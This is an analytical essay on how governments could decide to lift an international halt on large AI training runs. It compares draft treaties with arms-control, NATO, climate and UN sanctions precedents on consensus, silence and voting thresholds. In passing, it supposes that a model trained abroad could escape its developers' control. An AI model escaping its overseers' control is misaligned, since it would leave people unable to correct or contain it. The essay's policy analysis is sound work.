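In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It uses much of the same wording as the book's treaty, including the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the withdrawal clause. But its Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. If the two governments disagree on a proposed decision, it fails, and there is no fallback vote.

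The two countries could admit others to the Council later. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve changes. They also argue that no agreement can work without these two countries. The book's treaty would let the other 13 members of its Council outvote them, which neither country would be likely to accept.

Under this arrangement, the other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. A country that had placed its chips under international monitoring would have no vote on when the halt ended, and the United States and China could lift it over everyone else's objections.

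The agreement doesn't define consensus. MIRI's summary describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus", which merges two different rules. With two members the difference may seem academic, but it matters if one of them doesn't reply. The effect of silence varies from clause to clause:

- **A single run above 10²² FLOP** needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so silence stops it. In the book's treaty, silence would allow a run of the same size.
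- **A change to the training limit** is something the agreement's technical body may make, subject to a veto by either Council member. A veto has to be used, so silence lets the change stand.
- **An urgent change** by the Director-General lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so silence ends it.

The commentary on the amendment article contradicts the rule on the training limit. According to the commentary, the agreement can resist short-term pressure to relax the limits because relaxing them requires the Council's consensus. But if the technical body raised the limit and China didn't respond, the higher limit would apply under the articles and probably wouldn't under the commentary. The articles also set no deadline for a veto, so developers might not know when it was safe to start a training run.

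A deadlock could let the halt become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. The agreement restricts research on training methods to prevent this. If the restrictions failed to stop some of that research, the limit would gradually allow more capable models, and either government could let this continue by refusing to lower it. None of the drafts makes it harder to raise the limit than to lower it.

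### The conditions for lifting the halt

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest that governments might first want a strong field of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Its researchers should have years of success in solving such problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously. They could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

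These conditions appear in the explanation of the plan but not in the articles on amendment and duration. The United States and China could therefore lift the halt before meeting any of the conditions, and one government could refuse to lift it even after both countries had met them all.

A government might also want to end the halt for a reason unrelated to safety research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could suspect a secret project and have to weigh that danger against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. These leaders would probably have to decide quickly and with poor information.

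*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article VI, an international agency may lift the ban if it acquires "compelling evidence" that "they" can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to refer to the agency, which would also research highly powerful systems and so would be judging its own competence.

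In the draft, the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, and the text has no voting rule for it. The parties would meet every year to review the limit, but the draft has no rule for how they would make decisions or what happens if they disagree with the agency. The parties to the 1992 climate convention also left their voting rule for later, and they still haven't agreed on one.

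A separate clause in Miotti's draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, so lifting the computing limit would leave that ban in place. The draft has no amendment clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can end it if they all consent, so one government could probably stop the others from ending the outright ban. But the others could still withdraw, which takes six months, and they wouldn't have to give up their chips. If a leading AI country left, the halt might end in practice, whatever the agency thought of the evidence.

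### A pause built into chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint printed in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Owners would gradually retire the older chips. The three think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

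The proposal leaves the decision to begin a pause to policymakers and doesn't discuss who would end it. Under the plan, new chips could be designed to run only approved models, and researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Somebody would have to approve the models and the research, which is much like granting exceptions under the draft treaties.

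The design would affect how the pause ends even without a voting rule. Once the old chips were gone, a decision to resume training would have little effect until factories made new ones, so governments that opposed it would have more time to respond than the 24 hours in the book's treaty. Some of them might also be able to stop it alone. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. If the Dutch or German government blocked exports, it could delay training even if the other governments had agreed to resume. It would have much less power to do so early in the pause, while the old chips still existed.

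### Scientists who agree and states that don't object

These proposals use "consensus" to mean either agreement among scientists or agreement among states. Scher and colleagues use the first sense when they hope for "an established consensus" that alignment methods work, and the second when their Article III requires the Council to act by consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 uses the first sense when it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until the public strongly supported going ahead and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do so safely and keep the technology under control. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of 2025, as Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

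Diplomats count a silent state as part of a consensus, but a scientist who hasn't studied a question doesn't count towards the scientific consensus on it. A single scientist can't veto that consensus either. How much an objection counts depends on the evidence for it, much as it does when internet engineers decide by rough consensus.

Consensus among scientists could exist without consensus among governments, and vice versa. Scientists might agree that a new method was safe while a government that had fallen behind in AI objected to lifting the halt because its rivals would gain more. Or governments that feared a secret project might agree to resume training while scientists were still divided. Scientists also have no special authority to decide how much unemployment or shift in power a country should accept.

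None of the proposals explains how to tell when scientists have reached a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents did not put the risk that high, but few people would call this a consensus that such AI would be safe. If the share fell to 5 percent, governments would probably disagree about whether scientists had reached a consensus. Drafters who wanted to rely on scientific consensus would have to decide in advance whom to ask and how much dissent to allow.

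The halt would also limit the evidence available to scientists, who would have to judge larger models mainly from the behaviour of smaller ones. In both the book's treaty and MIRI's agreement, the technical staff may test models trained within the limits, and the results inform any change to those limits. Neither text requires the Council to follow the scientists' advice, and under the book's treaty a majority could raise the limit against it.

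AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary pause in the United States alone, until measures that allow training to resume are in place. That condition might be easier to check, because officials could verify whether companies had installed a required safeguard without first settling how dangerous superintelligence would be. They would still need to agree on which safeguards were enough, and scientists who disagreed about the danger would probably disagree about that too.

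## How would each practice change a decision to lift an AI halt?

No government has ever decided whether to lift an AI halt, so any answer has to rely on analogies with sanctions, arms control, climate talks and other settings where states have used consensus or unanimity. The analogies are imperfect, partly because governments could usually correct a bad decision in those settings, while nobody can reliably recall a dangerous AI model once it has spread.

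### A council of fifteen

Imagine an AI halt that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a council of 15 governments that can change the limit. Some members propose raising it to 10²⁵. Six governments are in favour, four are undecided, four have mild doubts and one is strongly opposed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so a tenfold increase in the limit would make runs of that size legal again. Developers could also use better methods than those used for these models. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, raising the limit tenfold would have about the same effect as two years of better methods.

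| Rule | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | Fails, with 6 of the 15 votes it needs | Nine governments would have to change their position |
| Unanimity with abstention allowed | Fails if the opponent votes against; passes 6–0 if it abstains | One vote |
| Silence procedure | Passes if the opponent doesn't object in time | Whether the others can press the opponent into silence, or it misses the deadline |
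| Chair's ruling over one objection | Passes | The chair |
| Consensus, then a simple majority of those present and voting | Passes 6–5 | The doubtful four vote against and the undecided four abstain |

The governments hold the same opinions in every row, but the table assumes that the four doubtful ones vote against the proposal only under the last rule, a majority vote, where each is one of several opponents. Under unanimity with abstention, a silence procedure or a chair's ruling, a single "no" or objection could block the proposal or at least force a confrontation, and a government with mild doubts may not want the blame for that.

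If one undecided government voted against, the 6–5 vote would become a 6–6 tie and the limit would stay. If the rule required two thirds of the votes cast, the supporters would need eight of the 11 votes and would lose.

Low attendance makes a simple majority even weaker. Suppose the quorum is ten, as in the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and three supporters and two doubtful governments are absent. Of the ten members present, the four undecided and one of the doubtful abstain. The three remaining supporters, a fifth of the council, then outvote the strong opponent and the other doubtful government 3–2 and raise the limit for the whole world.

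The nuclear test-ban treaty avoids this problem by counting all 51 members of its Executive Council, whether or not they attend. The council normally needs two thirds of them for a decision of substance (CTBTO, 2022). On the invented council, that would be ten of 15. The drawback is that staying away would have the same effect as voting against, so governments could keep the limit in place without ever defending it.

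The required majority matters even if members rarely vote. OPCW's *Executive Council* says that the council overseeing the chemical weapons ban has generally worked by consensus, although its rules provide for two-thirds votes. If the invented council also usually worked by consensus but could decide by simple majority, six supporters of lifting the halt who expected to win 6–5 would have little reason to compromise. If they needed ten votes, they would have to find out what the undecided governments might want, such as a limit lower than 10²⁵ or more testing first.

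### What a missing reply means

A silence procedure usually sets a different threshold from a vote, and it treats governments that don't reply as consenting. The effect of the second difference alone can be seen by comparing a rule that passes the proposal if ten members approve with one that passes it unless six object.

If all 15 governments reply, the two rules always give the same result, because ten approvals leave only five governments to object. But if the four undecided governments don't reply and the doubtful four join the strong opponent, the proposal has six approvals and five objections. It fails if it needs ten approvals, but passes if stopping it takes six objections. The four governments that didn't reply could have reversed either result, by all approving under the first rule or by any one objecting under the second.

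A government may fail to reply because the message reached the wrong ministry, because it buys its chips from a country that supports the increase, or because it has nobody who can judge the evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research their agreement would restrict, and most foreign ministries probably employ none of them.

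The draft treaties might also give these governments little information to judge by. Under the book's treaty, the international agency "may provide a summary" of its test results to member governments, but it doesn't have to. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body must share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, but the draft has no similar requirement for other parties. If silence counted in favour of lifting the halt, a government that stayed silent because it hadn't read the message, was dependent, or had no experts in its ministry would be recorded as judging that training was safe.

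One objection is that treating silence as support for the limit also counts an unread message as a judgment, in this case that training is dangerous. The limit could stay in place for years because a few ministers neglected to reply, just as amendments to the 1960 shipping safety treaty were held up. People might miss out on better medical models even though hardly anyone had decided to forbid them.

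The usual reply is that the two mistakes aren't equally bad. If the council wrongly keeps the limit, it can raise it at the next meeting, but if it wrongly raises the limit, somebody may train a model that nobody can contain. This argument is strong for people who think a model somewhat above the limit could be catastrophic. It is weaker for people who think the danger is small, because keeping the limit can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. A secret project outside the halt would also make waiting more dangerous. The choice of default therefore depends partly on how dangerous it would be to raise the limit, which is what the council is supposed to be deciding.

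A government without experts might also trust the agency's staff and see no need to reply. That is reasonable, but it could say so in a one-line letter. The letter would at least show that someone in the government had read the proposal, though it wouldn't prove that the government had acted freely, since a supplier that can press it to stay silent can probably also press it to sign.

### How arms-control treaties use silence

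Arms-control negotiators have treated silence as consent in some cases and as refusal in similar ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting government nor the one facing inspection may take part in that decision.

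Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, and the council has 96 hours to decide. With the same proportions on a council of 15, it would take 12 votes to stop a chemical weapons inspection and nine to start a test-ban inspection. Suppose six governments wanted to inspect a suspicious data centre, five were against it and four didn't answer. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test-ban rule.

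Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the council's silence can count as approval. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days, and they carry on unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop them. If they later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of all members vote within 72 hours to reject the recommendation. But a majority of all members must vote to approve drilling for samples or extending the inspection beyond 60 days.

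These clauses have never governed a real inspection, because the treaty isn't in force. But they show that negotiators can choose a default for each step, depending on which mistake worries them more. Drafters of an AI halt could do the same for starting an inspection, pausing a training run, lowering the limit and raising it.

The clause on ending an inspection is a problem for anyone who wants silence always to favour caution, because it lets inspectors end a check that governments approved even if most members say nothing. A supporter of faster lifting could ask why an AI agency's technical staff shouldn't have the same power. One difference is that ending an inspection doesn't make anything more dangerous, and a government can request another if new evidence appears. Raising a training limit, however, allows something new that may remain even if the decision is reversed.

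### Standing aside from a global risk

In 1999 Greece let NATO bomb Yugoslavia but kept its own forces out of combat. Similarly, according to FOI, Norway and Denmark have historically not allowed nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, and the alliance has accommodated them. A government in this position can let its allies act and still control most of what worries it, such as what its soldiers do or which weapons are kept on its territory.

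A doubtful government on the AI council could not protect itself this way. It could keep a limit of 10²⁴ at home after the council raised it to 10²⁵, but this would restrict only its own developers. If a model trained abroad helped someone design a pathogen, or escaped its developers' control, the doubtful government's citizens would be in danger too. The government would have accepted that risk by letting the proposal pass, even if it had put reservations on record.

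The contrast isn't absolute, since Greece couldn't opt out of a war's effects on its own region. More importantly, governments couldn't opt out of the halt either. The book's treaty would deny AI chips to countries that refused to join, and its members could act against an outsider that tried to build superintelligence. A country with many sick people and few doctors might lose a lot from a long halt, and abstaining when the council renewed the halt wouldn't exempt it.

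Everyone's exposure to a bad decision is therefore a reason to ask many governments, but it doesn't show whether their silence should count as agreement. It is a stronger argument against leaving the decision to a small council. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China may invite other parties to a "deliberative session", give them sensitive information and hear their views, but those parties don't get a vote, although a bad decision would affect them just as much.

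### If the opponent is the United States or China

Which government is strongly opposed makes no difference under most of the rules in the table, but it is probably the most important fact for a chair thinking of declaring consensus over that government's objection. When the chair of the climate talks overrode Bolivia in 2010, the talks continued because the other countries could carry on without Bolivia's support.

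Suppose China opposes raising the limit, but the chair declares that the council has raised it. The halt still depends on China, because a limit of 10²⁵ would achieve little unless inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. If China shut them out in response, other governments would have to assume that it was training larger models and might do the same, so a ruling meant to relax the halt slightly could end it. The same is true of the United States.

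The remaining members wouldn't have long to respond. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it on the rest of the world.

The other parties would still need the objector's cooperation after a small increase in the limit, but not after abolishing it. So a chair who thinks only about practical consequences has more reason to respect an objection to a small increase than an objection to ending the halt, even though ending the halt is riskier. That is a good reason not to leave the matter to the chair's judgment.

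The chair's conduct probably makes some difference, even though a great power could also leave after losing a vote. A government that loses under a voting rule it accepted has a weaker complaint than one whose objection the chair overrode under a consensus rule. Officials of the government that lost the vote may also find it easier to defend staying in the agreement if they can say the decision followed the rules.

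Respecting objections only from the United States and China would also show the four doubtful governments that their objections counted for less, though a small country's scientists may be the ones who notice a flaw in the safety tests. If the drafters think the halt can't survive without the two powers, they could give both a written veto, as Scher and colleagues do. Many governments would resent the veto, but they would know about it before joining.

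### How long members should wait

The book's treaty allows 24 hours between the failure of consensus and a vote. The test-ban treaty's Conference of all parties also waits 24 hours, then decides by two thirds of those present and voting. A day is long enough for delegates to call their capitals and try new wording, but far too short to test a claim that larger models are safe.

Even making a test model would take longer. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would realistically need about three days to train one model at the existing limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and researchers could begin examining it only after that. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody can confidently predict a new AI system's abilities before it is trained, so tests at the existing limit would leave some doubt about models at the new one.

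The book's treaty gives its agency 30 days, which the agency can extend, to review one training run below the limit. Its council gets one day to settle differences over raising the limit for everyone. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors have 60 days to find out whether there was a nuclear explosion in a particular area, and that treaty's council can give them up to 70 more. That question is much narrower than whether future AI models will be safe.

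A short deferral period would work as time for diplomacy if the rules required the agency to finish its tests before anyone proposed a new limit. But the book's treaty doesn't require any particular test, or specify how long before the vote members must see the results.

Governments also sometimes have to act quickly. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause by consensus within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But its members had all seen the attacks, and the decision didn't commit them to any particular action. They didn't agree on eight specific measures of assistance until 4 October. By contrast, if a council raised a training limit in a day, developers could start training under the new limit the next morning.

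Some governments might be unable to answer in a day. FOI points out that Germany needs a parliamentary majority to send forces on certain NATO operations abroad, and Hungary needs a two-thirds majority. If a country's law required a similar vote before it agreed to lift an AI halt, its parliament would not have time to vote within a deadline of hours. Under a silence procedure, the country would then count as having agreed.

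### What is wrong with asking everyone to sign

If silence is poor evidence of agreement, the council could require written approval from all 15 members. In the invented case, the supporters would have six signatures and need nine more. Even if eight of those nine governments signed, the last one could keep the limit unchanged.

Sweden's entry into NATO, for example, required ratification by every ally. Sweden applied in May 2022, but Türkiye did not finish ratifying until January 2024 and Hungary until March. FOI describes widespread exasperation among the allies and sharp criticism from American senators. Within days of Türkiye's ratification, the US government approved a large sale of F-16 fighter jets that Türkiye had wanted for years.

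The last hold-out on an AI council could ask for advanced chips, relief from sanctions or support in a border dispute in exchange for its signature. The signature would then show that it liked the offer, and would be no better evidence of safety than silence, which may reflect pressure.

Requiring ten approvals instead of 15 would weaken this kind of bargaining. The six supporters would need any four of the other nine governments, so if one undecided government asked for too much, they could try to persuade a doubtful one instead. But if none of the doubtful governments could be persuaded, the supporters would need all four undecided governments, and each could set its own terms for approving.

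The most serious objection is that frustrated supporters might give up on the council. Suppose the six governments in favour own most of the world's advanced chips and have waited three years for a tenth signature. They could withdraw and keep their chips, even if the treaty required them to surrender them, and the other nine would struggle to stop them. Training would then resume without inspectors or any limit, which is worse for the opponents than a lawful increase to 10²⁵.

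A treaty could relieve some of that pressure by making individual exemptions easier to obtain than a general increase. For instance, members could allow one supervised medical project and learn from it. The voting rules in the book's treaty may instead make individual exemptions harder to obtain than a general increase.

### Drafting choices

Drafters could reduce several of these problems, though every remedy has a cost.

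Under a rule of **express assent**, at least ten of the 15 members would have to approve a higher limit in writing and publish their reasons, including which test results they relied on. A government without experts could write that it relied on the agency's report. The council could check these reasons if the limit later proved too high, but governments would leave out anything secret, and some would copy their reasons from an ally. Six governments could also keep the limit in place for bad reasons by withholding approval.

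**The council could let silence lower the limit but never raise it.** The agency could propose a lower limit that would take effect unless six members objected. This would help the council keep up with better training methods even when governments were slow to reply. But a mistaken reduction could pass with almost no attention and then take ten approvals to undo. A government might also support a cut mainly to hurt a rival's developers. The treaty could partly address these problems by making any reduction passed by silence expire after a year unless the council voted to keep it.

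**One practice is to set a minimum deadline in calendar days.** Members might have at least 60 days to decide whether to raise the limit, starting when all of them had received the technical report. The council could shorten the deadline only for decisions to lower the limit. A fixed wait would be frustrating if the evidence was clear, and dangerous if a country outside the halt was about to finish a very large model. Sixty days is a guess. It would give ministries time to hire outside experts, but the experts might need longer to agree.

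**Objections would be clearly defined and easy to make.** A government could object by sending a short notice to a named official, who would have to acknowledge it. Any spoken statement that a government opposed adoption would also count. If it was unclear whether a speaker was objecting, as in Montreal in 2022, the chair would ask, "Do you object to adoption?" Some governments would probably object more often as a result. Because ten approvals would be needed anyway, an objection would only move the council from consensus to a count, so governments wouldn't have to give reasons for somebody to judge.

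The rules could bar the chair from declaring a decision while a member is asking to speak, and bar any government that sponsored the proposal from providing the chair. If anyone objected, the chair would have to count approvals. Opponents could use these protections to waste time, so the rules would also need to limit speeches.

A rule could go further and exclude governments with a direct interest, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by barring the requesting and inspected states from voting on an inspection. In a decision on the training limit, this would exclude every country with a leading AI developer, including the United States and China. Those countries would be very unlikely to accept it.

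A halt agreement should say in advance which voting rule applies to a disputed change. Otherwise, members who couldn't get ten approvals for a higher limit might call it a technical adjustment and use an easier procedure. Under a useful clause in the CTBTO's treaty text, members who disagree about whether a question is one of substance must treat it as one unless the majority required for substantive decisions says otherwise. With the same clause in an AI halt, a disputed change would need ten approvals unless ten members agreed that it didn't. But minor corrections could then take months if one government insisted that they were substantive.

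### A limit that returns

A council could also raise the limit for a fixed period. The UN Security Council used a related method, called "snapback", when it lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. If a state in the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. This in effect reversed the usual veto, because one permanent member could force the sanctions to return but could not prevent their return alone.

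France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this process in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council, which also has 15 members, voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The resolution needed nine votes in favour and got four, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions came back.

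On the AI council, a higher limit might last two years and then return to 10²⁴ unless ten members approved it again. Supporters would have to keep making their case as evidence came in. The four undecided members might agree more readily to a trial than to a permanent change. If all four joined the six supporters, the limit would rise with exactly ten approvals. It would then fall again if even one of those governments changed its mind at renewal.

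Members might still disagree about whether the old limit had returned. Before the vote of 19 September, Russia argued that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. An automatic expiry date would leave less room for that argument than a procedure that begins with a complaint.

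Developers would also know the date and might rush to finish their largest runs before it, leaving less time for safety testing. Companies might not build data centres that they could use fully for only two years. Restored sanctions can largely recreate the pressure that existed before the Council lifted them. Restoring a training limit would stop new runs, but the models trained in the meantime would still exist, so the council would also have to decide in advance whether developers could keep using them.
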